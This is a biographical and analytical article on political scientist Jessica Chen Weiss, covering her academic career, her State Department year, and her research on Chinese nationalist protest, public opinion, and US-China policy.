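# Jessica Chen Weiss: her career from Cornell to the State Department and Johns Hopkins SAIS

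## Education and academic posts at Yale and Cornell

Jessica Chen Weiss is an American political scientist who studies how China's domestic politics shapes its foreign policy. She holds the David M. Lampton chair in China studies at SAIS, Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies in Washington, D.C., where she directs the Institute for America, China, and the Future of Global Affairs (ACF). Before that, she taught at Yale and Cornell and spent a year at the State Department.

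The fullest record of Weiss's early career is her curriculum vitae (Weiss 2019), which she last updated on 15 April 2019. A copy is on Congress's website. The record after that date consists of short official biographies, such as the SAIS announcement in the China and the World Program's *Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace, Renowned China Experts, to Join SAIS* and the 21st Century China Center's profile, *Jessica Chen Weiss*. These biographies agree on which posts she held but give few dates for the academic ones.

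### Stanford, the Carter Center and FACES

Weiss grew up in Seattle and earned a BA in political science at Stanford in 2003, with distinction and a minor in economics. In 2001 she won a David L. Boren Scholarship, a federal award for study abroad, and in her junior year she was elected to the honor society Phi Beta Kappa. She also published two articles in Stanford journals, one in 2002 on whether American aid to Egypt had pursued conflicting goals and one in 2003 on electoral reform and China's legislatures, the people's congresses.

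As an undergraduate, Weiss was a summer intern for the Carter Center, the nonprofit founded by former president Jimmy Carter. In the China Focus interview *Sitting down with Jessica Chen Weiss*, she recalled living in Baoji, Shaanxi, and then in Chengdu, Sichuan. Chinese villagers vote for the committees that run local affairs. Weiss went with officials from the Ministry of Civil Affairs to a village election site and a county-level training session. She said the experiment "didn't go very far", but she came away thinking that China could still change in ways outsiders cannot foresee. She gave no year for the internship and left it off her 2019 CV, so this account rests on her recollection.

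The student group she founded, the Forum for American/Chinese Exchange at Stanford (FACES), is much better documented. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and China detained the American crew on the island of Hainan. FACES began soon afterward, according to a letter by Jean Oi in the group's *welcome to the forum for american-chinese exchange at stanford*. Oi, a Stanford political scientist, has advised FACES from the start. The group brings students from the two countries together for conferences. The Stanford Daily's *FACES conference unites Chinese, U.S. delegates* describes a later year in which the same 40 delegates were to meet twice, at Stanford in the spring and at one of the group's Chinese chapters in October. More than 850 people have taken part since 2001.

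Accounts differ slightly on who founded the group. The Stanford Daily credited "several Stanford students", whereas *FSi Student Led Initiatives*, a page from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, names Weiss alone. They could both be right if she led a small circle of founders. Her dates as president are also uncertain. FACES's *Our Alumni* gives 2001–2, while Weiss gives 2001 to 2003. She chaired and organized what she calls the first annual forum, a week-long conference at Stanford that ended on 4 May 2003, so she was still closely involved in the spring of her graduation, whatever her title was by then. In April 2012 she returned to give the group's tenth-anniversary address.

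### Doctorate at UC San Diego

Weiss began graduate work in political science at the University of California, San Diego, in 2003 and finished her PhD in 2008. She held a National Science Foundation fellowship in the "Public Policy and Nuclear Threats" training program throughout. She spent the summer of 2004 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, researching China and the North Korean nuclear crisis.

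Her dissertation turned to street protest. By September 2006, she was presenting work on anti-foreign demonstrations at the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association (APSA). A Fulbright-Hays fellowship for doctoral research abroad supported her in 2006–07, and in 2007 she was a visiting scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She also had a fellowship from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). IGCC's *Jessica Weiss* summarizes her thesis as arguing that leaders of non-democracies can use domestic politics for international gain by allowing nationalist protests against foreign states.

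UC San Diego gave Weiss its Peggy Quon Prize in 2008, for the doctoral candidate in political science judged most likely to contribute to the scientific study of politics. In 2009 she won a more important prize, the Helen Dwight Reid Award, which the American Political Science Association (APSA) gives to the best dissertation in international relations, law and politics. APSA's *Merze Tate / Helen Dwight Reid Award Recipients* lists 19 winners from 2001 to 2019, and hers is the only dissertation from UC San Diego. APSA later renamed the prize after Merze Tate, a historian of diplomacy. Weiss chaired the prize committee in 2017. APSA's *Awards for Program Book* lists that year's winner as Rochelle Terman, for a dissertation on human rights and the politics of shame.

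Between her doctorate and her first teaching job, Weiss spent 2008–09 at Princeton as a postdoctoral fellow in the Princeton-Harvard China and the World Program, which prepares young scholars to work on China's foreign relations.

### Yale, 2009 to 2015

Yale hired Weiss as an assistant professor of political science in 2009. At American universities, this is the junior rank on the path to tenure, a permanent appointment that the university can end only for grave cause, such as serious misconduct or a financial emergency. Assistant professors usually work on a fixed term, and after about six years the university reviews their research and teaching to decide whether to grant tenure. Those who are denied it normally have to leave. The higher ranks are associate professor, which usually comes with tenure, and then full professor.

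Weiss was at Yale for six years. For most of that time she was also a research fellow at its MacMillan Center for International and Area Studies, and she spent 2011–12 as a visiting scholar at Ohio State University. She taught Chinese foreign relations, state and society in post-Mao China, and anti-Americanism in world politics, according to the biography held by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She testified before the commission on 4 April 2013 about China's maritime disputes in the East and South China Seas.

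In these years Weiss also published the work that led to her senior post. Her study of nationalist protest was the lead article in the first 2013 issue of *International Organization*, a leading journal in international relations. Oxford University Press published her book on the same subject, *Powerful Patriots*, in 2014. From 2011 to 2013 she was also a member of the Public Intellectuals Program of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries. In May 2014 she accompanied a delegation of senior congressional staff to Beijing as its scholar-escort.

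### Cornell and the Zak chair

Weiss moved to Cornell's Department of Government as an associate professor in 2015, according to her CV. An undated notice in Diverse, a magazine about American higher education, confirms that she came directly from her assistant professorship at Yale. She probably moved that summer, since she was helping to run a workshop at Yale in late April and spoke at a Cornell conference on 26 September. She does not list the date she received tenure, but she must have had it by August 2021, when she entered government on a fellowship open only to tenured scholars.

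At Cornell she was director of graduate studies for her department in 2016–17 and again from 2018, and in spring 2019 she taught a seminar called "Becoming a China Hand". From 2016 to 2019 she was part of a team with a $149,993 grant to study China's cities. In 2019 she won $35,000 in seed money to lead a project on Chinese society, media and attitudes to the world.

Her last title at Cornell was Michael J. Zak Professor for China and Asia-Pacific Studies. A named chair is a senior professorship named after a donor or someone the donor wants to honor. The money typically goes into an endowment, and the income helps pay for the holder's salary or research. Universities use such chairs to recruit and keep prominent scholars, so holding one is a mark of standing.

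Zak studied engineering and took two years of Chinese at Cornell, graduated in 1975, and later became a venture capitalist. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *C.U. Celebrates New Asia-Pacific Major* (2005), the Hainan collision, which also led to the creation of FACES, made him think about how to improve relations between the United States and China. He proposed an undergraduate major in China and Asia-Pacific Studies and gave the program $5 million. Students in the major had to take three years of Chinese before their senior year and spend one semester in Washington and another in Beijing. At the 2005 celebration, Cornell also dedicated a Michael J. Zak Chair of History for U.S.-China Relations, with the historian Chen Jian as its first holder. Weiss's chair had a different name and was in a different department. Her published biographies do not make clear whether it is the same endowment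 under a new title or a second one from the same donor.

The year in which Weiss received Cornell's Zak professorship is uncertain. In April 2019 she still listed herself as an associate professor, with no chair. She had the title by 11 November 2022, when it appeared in the author's note to her *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Biden's Chance With China* (Weiss, 2022). Asia Society's *Two New Senior Fellows Join the Center for China Analysis* (2022) calls her the Zak professor and is datelined 19 January 2022, but it also says her government service ended in July 2022, so the dateline is almost certainly a slip for January 2023. She therefore received the chair between April 2019 and November 2022, but it is unclear whether this was before or after her time in Washington. Cornell was using the title in November 2023, when Glaser (2023), in *C&WP alum Jessica Chen Weiss interviewed after Xi Dinner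 in SFO*, also described Weiss as a faculty member in the university's Brooks School of Public Policy.

While a professor at Cornell, Weiss served from August 2021 to July 2022 as a senior advisor to the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department office that gives the secretary of state longer-range strategic advice. George Kennan, the diplomat associated with the policy of containing the Soviet Union, set it up in 1947. Most of the department is organized by region or subject and handles current business, while the planning staff is free to question existing policy and often brings in outsiders. Weiss came on a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship that places tenured scholars of international relations in government for a limited time. The council is a membership organization and think tank. She was on sabbatical from Cornell that year, according to MIT Seminar XXI's *Jessica Chen Weiss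 Session Overview*, so she kept her professorship. She returned to it and stayed until SAIS appointed her from 1 July 2024.

### Editorial work

Weiss's main editorial job was at *The Monkey Cage*, a blog where political scientists explained their research to general readers. She had written for it long before becoming an editor. Her first listed piece, on anti-Japanese demonstrations in China, appeared in September 2012, a year before *The Washington Post* began to carry the blog. Later pieces covered the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, Chinese public opinion on the South China Sea, and Donald Trump's December 2016 phone call with Taiwan's president.

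In February 2017, Seay, Lynch and colleagues (2017) announced in *New editors, new initiatives and other announcements here at The Monkey Cage* that Weiss would be one of three new editors at the blog. She would join that summer to "help edit and expand" its coverage of China and East Asia, and they acknowledged that the site had probably published too little scholarship on the region. Weiss's CV dates her editorship from 2018. That is the safer date for the formal role, since the announcement only described a plan, though she may have begun helping earlier.

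She also kept writing for the blog. In one piece she criticized Kiron Skinner, then the director of policy planning in the first Trump administration, for describing the contest with China as a fight with "a really different civilization". Skinner got in touch, and Weiss went to see her in Washington. Weiss told China Focus that she came away thinking the remark was off the cuff and did not reflect a deeply racialized view of the world. Weiss joined the policy planning office herself in 2021.

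The end date of her editorship is less clear. She listed it as current in April 2019, and the 2024 SAIS announcement does not mention it. The blog's partnership with the *Post* ended in December 2022, and a successor site, *Good Authority*, now keeps the archive.

Up to April 2019, Weiss's CV lists peer reviewing for 27 journals, including *International Security*, *World Politics* and *The China Quarterly*, but no seat on an academic journal's editorial board. At the time, she was also editing a book with the political scientists Karrie Koesel and Valerie Bunce that compared citizens and the state in Russia and China. It was under contract with Oxford University Press. The three had run a workshop on a closely related theme at Cornell in September 2016.

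## Research on Chinese nationalism and public opinion

Weiss's best-known scholarly work is on nationalist protests, street demonstrations in China against a foreign government. She studied why the Chinese authorities allow some of these protests and stop others, and how that choice affects China's dealings with the targeted country. She first used interviews and case studies, and later surveys.

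Weiss's 2008 dissertation, *Powerful Patriots*, drew on 12 months of field research and more than 100 interviews with officials, activists, protesters and foreign policy experts in mainland China, Hong Kong and Japan. Her 2013 article in *International Organization*, *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, applied its argument to two crises between China and the United States. Her 2014 book, which has the same main title as the dissertation, contains seven case studies from 1985 to 2012, two about protests against the United States and five about those against Japan. By then she had interviewed over 170 people and spent about 14 months on field research, according to Northwest Asian Weekly, a Seattle newspaper.

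### How protest can work as a signal

The government's record is uneven, even when the target and the grievance are much the same. These are the main cases in the dissertation, with 2012 added from the book:

| Year | Target | Occasion | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Japan | Prime minister's visit to the Yasukuni war shrine | Allowed |
| 1990 and 1996 | Japan | Disputed islands in the East China Sea | Stopped |
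| 1999 | United States | Bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Allowed |
| 2001 | United States | Collision of military aircraft near Hainan | Stopped |
| 2003 | United States | Invasion of Iraq | Stopped, then allowed two weeks later |
| 2005 | Japan | Bid for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council | Allowed |
| 2012 | Japan | Disputed islands in the East China Sea | Allowed |

When Weiss finished the dissertation, Beijing had never allowed popular demonstrations over Taiwan, the issue she considered most important to Chinese nationalists.

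Her explanation starts with audience costs in democracies, the domestic political damage a leader suffers for backing down after taking a public stand against another state. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that these costs can help a leader in a crisis, because a president's public threat is more believable if voters would punish a retreat. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so foreign governments have less reason to believe them when they say that the public will not let them compromise. In her dissertation, Weiss imagines an autocrat telling an elected leader, "You may have Congress, but I have mobs!" She argues that protests can make Chinese leaders' claims of public pressure believable.

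The mechanism depends on protest being dangerous to the government that allows it. When people see the police letting a march go ahead, more join, and some may then discover that they share grievances against their own rulers. A protest is fairly easy to stop before it starts, but much harder once it has grown and spread to other cities. A government that already intends to give way has little reason to run this risk, so when Beijing allows a protest, the other side can infer that it is probably serious.

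The crowds also make it harder for the Chinese government to back down, because a concession might turn them against it. The foreign government then has to choose between making a concession itself and risking both a diplomatic breakdown and unrest in China. Weiss notes that this gives Beijing leverage only if the foreign government prefers China's present leaders to whoever might replace them. She thinks foreign governments generally do, since a nationalist uprising would probably bring a more belligerent government to power.

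Stopping a protest sends the opposite signal. It angers nationalists, who may accuse the government of being unpatriotic. According to the publisher's summary of *Powerful Patriots* on ChinaFile, a government that represses protest shows that it will use up domestic political capital for the sake of cooperation. It also keeps its freedom to compromise.

Chinese leaders have used this kind of argument in negotiations. In June 1987 Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, warned Japanese ministers that new disputes would anger young people and that "it will become impossible to control them". In the talks on China's entry to the World Trade Organization, Premier Zhu Rongji convinced the American negotiator Charlene Barshefsky that he could lose his job, and got the foreign ownership share for telecommunications and insurance reduced from 51 to 50 percent. Japanese officials blamed the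 2005 protests for their country's failure to win a permanent Security Council seat, but this is weaker evidence because other countries also opposed the plan to enlarge the council, and the protests gave Japanese officials a convenient explanation.

Some earlier scholars thought that the Chinese government was too weak to stop nationalist protests, or too afraid of looking unpatriotic. Others thought that it stirred them up to distract people from problems at home, or that rival factions used them against each other. Weiss accepts that these accounts contain important insights, but says they cannot explain why some protests happen and others don't. A government too weak to stop protests could not detain activists the night before one, and a government that simply wanted a distraction would have no reason to. Factions compete all the time, so their rivalry alone cannot explain why protests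 happen in one year and not another.

### The embassy bombing and the plane collision

The 2013 article compares two crises two years apart. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had hit the wrong building, but many people in China did not believe this. Crowds stoned the US embassy in Beijing, and protesters in Chengdu set fire to the American consul general's residence. Hu Jintao, then vice president, said on television that the government supported lawful protests, and warned against disorder. President Bill Clinton publicly apologized. The United States later agreed to pay $28 million for damage to the Belgrade embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic buildings.

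The second crisis began in April 2001, when a Chinese and an American military plane collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days after their plane landed on the island. Many Chinese were again angry at the United States, but this time the authorities prevented demonstrations. China released the crew after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance.

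Weiss argues that China's handling of protest changed what American officials believed about its resolve. In her account, the protests in 1999 showed them that China's leaders would suffer politically if they let the matter drop, and the absence of protests in 2001 showed that the leaders wanted a settlement.

The comparison is strong because Jiang Zemin led China in both years, and in both crises the American military had been involved in Chinese deaths. It also helps test the political scientist Peter Gries's argument that the authorities could not suppress the 1999 protesters and had to plead with them for calm. Two years later the same government kept people off the streets, which suggests that it could have done more to hold them back in 1999, at least in the first hours.

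But the crises also differed in ways unrelated to signaling. An attack on an embassy that kills three civilians is a greater provocation than a collision between two military aircraft, so the 1999 protests may have been much harder to prevent. They also came a few weeks before the tenth anniversary of the killings around Tiananmen Square, which made it riskier both to let students march, as Weiss's argument requires, and to use force against them, which fits Gries's. In 2001, China was holding 24 Americans, which gave it a strong bargaining position even without protests.

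Interviews and memoirs can show that American officials noticed how China handled the protests and drew conclusions from it. They are weaker evidence of how much this mattered, because officials remember selectively and cannot know what they would have done if Beijing had made the opposite choice.

### Permission or weakness

The most critical review of the book is by Yana Zuo of Shanghai Jiaotong University. In *Weiss, Powerful Patriots*, Zuo praises its detail and its range of sources, which include yearbooks, officials' memoirs and online discussions, but does not find the overall argument convincing. One complaint is that Weiss promises in her theoretical chapter to show how regime instability, state weakness and conflicts among leaders affect the handling of protests, but says little about these factors in the case studies. This may be a fair criticism of how systematically she examined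 them, but she did not ignore other explanations, since her dissertation has separate sections on them for 2005 and for the 1999 and 2001 crises.

Zuo's objection about intentions is harder to answer. Weiss sometimes reasons that if Beijing had wanted to look tougher, it would have been more lenient toward protesters. But a government can ban protests and still show firmness through military maneuvers or economic sanctions, so a ban does not prove that Beijing wants to compromise. When China detained the American crew in 2001, for example, it prevented protests but still took a tough position for 11 days.

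It is also hard to tell which protests the government permitted. Weiss compares the authorities to a traffic light, with the protesters "in the driver's seat". But a crowd outside a foreign embassy looks much the same whether the police let it through or failed to stop it. The best evidence usually comes from before the crowd has grown. Police who detain known activists in advance, or break up a gathering as soon as it forms, are clearly able to act. If they do this in one dispute but stand aside in a similar one, permission is the more likely explanation.

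Weiss also tracked online news in March and April 2005, and found coverage of petitions against Japan but none during the major marches. This suggests that officials were trying to limit the protests even while they tolerated them. She then compared anti-Japanese protests on the mainland and in Hong Kong from 1978 to 2005. People in Hong Kong were much freer to demonstrate, so protests there are a rough guide to when an incident had made people angry enough to march. If the mainland was quiet at the same time, a plausible reason is that officials held protesters back. The guide is only rough because Hong Kong had its own activists and its own history with Japan.

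Even with this evidence, some cases are hard to classify. According to The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014), Weiss argues in her book that Beijing suppressed small protests over the disputed islands in 2010 to protect its relations with Japan. Zuo, describing the same book, lists the 2010 protests among those that Beijing permitted. The authorities probably stopped some gatherings that year and tolerated others, in which case neither label fits the whole year.

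Weiss's theory requires Beijing to have some control over protests, but not complete control. If it could end any protest at will, allowing one would carry little risk, and foreigners would learn little from the decision. If it had no control, there would be no decision for them to interpret. Weiss argues that control declines as a protest grows, so the government can choose early on whether to stop it but takes a risk by waiting. If this is right, foreign governments should pay most attention to what the police do in the first day or so.

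Zuo also doubts that any of this is unique to authoritarian states. Many countries that became independent after the Second World War built their national identity partly on resentment of foreign powers, and some of them are democracies. To show that regime type matters, Weiss would need to compare how democracies handle similar protests. The objection weakens her general conclusions more than her account of China.

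Later work has applied reasoning close to Weiss's to nationalist anger online rather than in street protests. Andrew Chubb's *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (2026) examines the 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. Chubb argues that a wave of online nationalism drew attention to China's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting China's seizure of the shoal. He also argues that the state's visible management of that anger gave assurance that the threats were conditional.

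### What surveys show about Chinese opinion

Protesters are a small and unusual part of the population, so studying them cannot reveal what most Chinese people want. In "How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?", published in the *Journal of Contemporary China* in March 2019, Weiss used five surveys from between 1998 and 2016. Kelley (2019), in *How hawkish is the Chinese public?*, describes the samples:

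- two surveys by a Peking University research center, which reached nearly 2,600 urban adults and 358 members of the elite
- a survey on maritime disputes with 1,413 urban residents
- the Beijing Area Study, which sampled residents of the capital 11 times between 1998 and 2015
- a survey of 5,445 internet users that Weiss directed with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale

Most survey respondents wanted China to rely more on military strength and to spend more on defense. Most also approved of sending troops to take back disputed islands in the East and South China Seas. Internet users and elites were even more hawkish. The samples were mostly urban, so the results are much weaker evidence of opinion in rural China.

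The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Weiss told Kelley that support for sending troops would fall by 20 percent if the wording made clear that a fight would follow, which suggests that many respondents liked the idea of taking back the islands without having thought much about a war. In *Public Opinion in China*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu argue that many Chinese are very patriotic but very few would support war for patriotic goals. They find this especially among wealthier and better educated people, which is in tension with Weiss's finding about elites. More recently, China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reported that the Chinese public was willing to bargain and make concessions over territory in response to hypothetical proposals. Support for force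 was also limited elsewhere, with 28 percent in favor of sending troops to help Russia in Ukraine and 44 percent against.

Weiss's results on young people qualified earlier research by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. As ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* explains, his Beijing data indicated that young people were becoming less nationalistic and that popular nationalism had not caused China's harsher foreign policy under Xi Jinping. Weiss pointed out that most surveys had measured national identity, such as how strongly people feel Chinese, rather than what they want their government to do. Young people in her surveys were perhaps no more nationalist in identity than their elders but may have been more hawkish on policy, a result compatible with Johnston's.

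Some readers took her study as a warning that Beijing would start conflicts abroad to calm people at home. *China's Growing Hawkishness*, a commentary in the conservative American outlet Washington Free Beacon, predicted this as China's economy slowed. Weiss disagreed, saying that a hawkish public can make leaders more cautious because leaders may raise expectations they cannot meet. She also pointed out that China had no record of starting wars as a diversion. The surveys cannot settle this argument because they measure what people wanted, not how leaders responded.

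### Experiments on threats and provocation

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Dafoe used two survey experiments to test whether Chinese leaders face anything like audience costs. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between their answers probably comes from the story. One of Weiss and Dafoe's experiments used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. The researchers then asked respondents how well they thought the government was performing.

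People disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened to use force, as would be expected if authoritarian leaders face audience costs. But they approved of vague threats even when no action followed. Weiss had described this result earlier in Good Authority's *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*, dating the experiments to between October 2015 and March 2016. Foreign governments should therefore not treat all tough language from Beijing alike. A specific threat of force puts the leadership's reputation at home at risk, while bluster may win it approval with little danger.

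Li and Chen (2018) ran experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults and found that empty threats and commitments led to substantial disapproval, because people worried about China's international reputation. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022), Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, including Weiss, studied what happens when leaders accuse another country of provoking China. They used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, which compares groups separated by outside events rather than by researchers. They argue that leaders who invoke a provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act.

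*Can China Back Down?*, published in *International Security*, describes a survey experiment about an imagined conflict with Japan. The results suggest that China's leaders could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions, appealing to China's peaceful identity or accepting UN mediation. If so, a public commitment constrains them less than the basic theory implies. Street protesters might be harder to calm than survey respondents, but the experiment could not test that.

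Censorship affects all of this research. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, notes that restrictions on polling make it hard for anyone outside the state to survey Chinese citizens. People may also hide criticism of the government, even in an anonymous survey, and censorship limits what they know about a dispute. Weiss and Dafoe examined in their appendix whether self-censorship had weakened their results. Self-censorship distorts experiments less than ordinary polls. If every group is equally afraid to criticize the government, measured approval will be too high in all of them, but comparing them can still be informative. The comparison is less reliable if one version of the story makes people more nervous than another. Even a reliable drop in approval does not measure political danger, because Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out.

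### Domestic politics and international order

Weiss later applied her interest in domestic politics to a wider range of issues with Jeremy Wallace, another political scientist who studies China. Their 2021 article in *International Organization*, "Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order", examines why China supports some international rules and resists others. The liberal international order is the set of institutions and norms, including open trade and human rights, that the United States and its allies promoted after 1945. Weiss had written about China's aims in this order for general readers in her 2019 essay "A World Safe for Autocracy?"

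Weiss and Wallace explain China's choices with two variables. Centrality is how much an issue matters to the Communist Party's hold on power. Heterogeneity is how much groups within China disagree about it, including ministries, local governments and companies. They expect Beijing to be least flexible on central issues that cause little domestic disagreement, such as territorial sovereignty. Climate change is more divisive because local governments and industries have different interests in it, and such divisions can make an international promise harder to carry out at home. The article also covers trade and exchange rates, internet governance, arms control and humanitarian intervention.

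These cases illustrate the framework but do not test it. Centrality in particular is hard to measure. If an observer infers that an issue is central because Beijing refuses to compromise on it, the explanation becomes circular. A proper test would need evidence other than China's behavior abroad of how much an issue matters to the party.

In 2020, Weiss, Karrie Koesel and Valerie Bunce published the book they had been editing, *Citizens and the State in Authoritarian Regimes: Comparing China and Russia*. The contributors examine how the two regimes differ in their relations with society, what citizens think of their governments and want from them, and how leaders keep citizens and officials in line. In February 2020, the editors drew on the book in a piece, listed by Good Authority, about an argument among Democratic presidential candidates over who counts as a dictator. The book compares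 China with another authoritarian state, which *Powerful Patriots* did only briefly, but it does not include the comparison with democracies that Zuo had asked for.

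## The State Department year and her argument about US policy

Weiss was writing about American policy toward China well before she worked on it in government. In June 2019 she published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which many officials and diplomats read. Politicians in Washington were then abandoning engagement, the policy of drawing China into trade and international institutions, for competition or even containment. The FBI director, Christopher Wray, had called China "a whole-of-society threat".

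In *A World Safe for Autocracy?*, Weiss (2019) argued that this fear rested on a misreading of China's leaders, who were trying to protect the Communist Party's rule. Their efforts helped other authoritarian governments, but she saw no plan to topple democracies or spread a Chinese system. She also thought other countries would struggle to copy China. Citing the economist Barry Naughton, she pointed to its enormous internal market, abundant labor and a government that was both authoritarian and committed to moving away from central planning.

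China had used its UN Security Council veto to shield authoritarian governments, but it had also voted for sanctions on Iran and North Korea and pressed Sudan to accept peacekeepers in Darfur. In 2011 it chose not to block the military intervention in Libya.

Weiss acknowledged that China was doing harm abroad. The Chinese Communist Party had bought or pressured Chinese-language media in other countries to silence critics, and had made foreign airlines remove references to Taiwan from their websites. She wrote that containment might be the right response if Beijing were bent on destroying democracy. She thought it was not, so she wanted the United States to repair its own democracy, confront China over specific abuses and work with it on climate change. Her argument depends a good deal on Beijing's intentions, which outsiders can only infer. Pressure on newspapers damages free speech whatever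 the motive, but Weiss thought laws against foreign interference could limit the damage.

In October 2015 Weiss testified before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee about Xi Jinping's state visit. On 16 May 2019 she testified before the House Intelligence Committee at a hearing called "China's Digital Authoritarianism", according to her list of publications and appearances, *Essays and Op-Eds*. Her June 2019 essay also discussed digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology to monitor and control citizens. Chinese companies had sold surveillance systems to countries including Ecuador, Iran, Kenya, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, which made it cheaper for governments to watch their people. But she argued that selling these systems was different from trying to remake other governments, and that their effects depended on local politics. Ecuador had too few police officers to monitor the cameras,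 and a new administration began investigating how its predecessor had used them.

By 2021 President Joe Biden was describing world politics as a contest between democracy and autocracy. That June, Weiss and the Cornell political scientist Tom Pepinsky published "The Clash of Systems?" in *Foreign Affairs*, urging Washington to avoid ideological competition with Beijing. Weiss told The China Project's Sinica podcast that she shared Biden's concern about democracy, but thought the threat came "largely from forces within". She joined his administration two months later.

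### The fellowship

Weiss spent her sabbatical year, from August 2021 to July 2022, as a senior advisor to the Policy Planning Staff. The Council on Foreign Relations placed her there through its International Affairs Fellowship for Tenured International Relations Scholars.

Weiss sought out the fellowship. She told the writer Ian Johnson that a phone call with her mother in about 2020 had pushed her toward public debate. Her mother had described being afraid to go outside because of violence against Asian Americans. Weiss had come to think that America's preoccupation with China could damage its own society.

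Her work in the job is thinly documented. In a podcast interview soon after she left, The China Project's *An 'affirmative vision' for U.S.-China relations*, she said she had worked on American leadership in international organizations, tensions over Taiwan, and the United States' ability to attract foreign talent. She did not name any memo, speech or negotiation she had contributed to. Johnson describes the job as helping to shape policy toward China. That fairly describes an advisor's role, but no public evidence shows whether her advice changed any decision.

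On 4 February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement of partnership. In The Wire China's *Jessica Chen Weiss on Stepping Back From the Brink* (2022), Weiss recalled that officials had expected China to react to the American boycott of the Beijing Winter Olympics and to Biden's Summit for Democracy, but not in this way. She credited the administration with deterring China from sending Russia weapons.

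She also concluded that public debate was limiting what officials could do. Some of them wanted steadier relations with Beijing but worried about looking weak. People at think tanks told her they made their views sound more hawkish than they were, and she had received similar advice. She did not think racial hostility was shaping policy inside the administration. Officials took care to say "PRC", for People's Republic of China, so that criticism of the government would not fall on people of Chinese descent.

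In her October 2023 interview with China Focus, Weiss said the year had a "big impact" on her sense of how dangerous the decline in relations had become. She said academics mostly try to explain what is happening, while policymakers have to decide what they are aiming for, and that she had since been trying to work out the terms on which the United States and China could coexist. This was mostly a change of emphasis, since her 2019 essay had ended with recommendations, and in September 2020 she and the analyst Ali Wyne had published a *New York Times* op-ed called "America, Don't Try to Out-China China".

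### The China Trap

A month after leaving the State Department, Weiss published the essay that made her widely known, with a note that the views were her own. Weiss (2022), in *The China Trap*, warned against zero-sum competition, a rivalry in which each side treats the other's gain as its own loss. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. China has become more repressive at home and more coercive abroad, so Americans have good reason to be alarmed.
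2. American policy has changed too, and each government's efforts to protect itself now provoke the other.
3. Washington has not decided what outcome it could accept short of total victory, so it tries to counter almost everything China does.
4. This raises the risk of war, gets in the way of solving shared problems and harms American society.
5. China's leaders have enough at stake that they might respond to an effort to reduce tensions.
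6. The United States should therefore decide what kind of world it wants, judge its policies by whether they help bring that about, and discuss terms of coexistence with Beijing.

Weiss dates the change in China's behavior to 2008, four years before Xi took power. The financial crisis that year convinced Chinese leaders that they had little left to learn from American economic management, and unrest in Tibet before the Beijing Olympics strengthened their belief that foreigners were working against them. If she is right, a successor to Xi would not necessarily return to the earlier, more cautious policy.

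Her account of the spiral uses the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations. One state arms or finds allies to make itself safer, a rival sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe. In *The China Trap* she lists American tariffs, sanctions and limits on scientific exchange among the measures that have convinced Beijing that the United States will never accept a powerful China. She still thinks engagement was the right choice, because it brought China into the international system and the alternative would have been worse.

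She told The China Project that the US response to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched, was an example of reflexive opposition. The United States tried and failed to discourage its allies from joining, and in her view the bank has mostly behaved like other development banks.

To show the harm at home, the essay cites a 2021 American Physical Society survey in which 43 percent of foreign physicists studying or starting their careers in the United States found the country unwelcoming. In a survey by the Asian American Scholar Forum, 67 percent of faculty of Chinese origin said they had considered leaving. These figures are good evidence of anxiety but weaker evidence that the United States is losing scientists, since many people who consider leaving a country stay.

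Her fifth premise is the most disputed. Weiss acknowledges that Beijing may be too distrustful or too confident to respond. But China is still the weaker power, its economic prospects are uncertain, and the political scientist Andrew Chubb has found that its leaders acted less assertively in places such as the South China Sea when their legitimacy was challenged at home. She therefore proposes small steps that each side could take without a formal concession, such as operating their militaries less often around the Taiwan Strait. She argues that Taiwan's defense hardly depends on whether American forces pass through the strait four times a year or 24. The experiment would risk little, because the United States could resume its earlier schedule if China did not respond.

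### Assurances over Taiwan

Weiss thinks a war would most likely start over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The United States has long followed a policy of "strategic ambiguity", declining to say whether it would fight if China attacked. It also has a "one China" policy, under which it has only unofficial relations with Taiwan.

In October 2022, Weiss and fellow China specialists Thomas Christensen, Taylor Fravel, Bonnie Glaser and Andrew Nathan published a *Foreign Affairs* essay on avoiding war over Taiwan through "threats, assurances, and effective deterrence". Weiss, Glaser and Christensen wrote about the subject again in the magazine's January/February 2024 issue.

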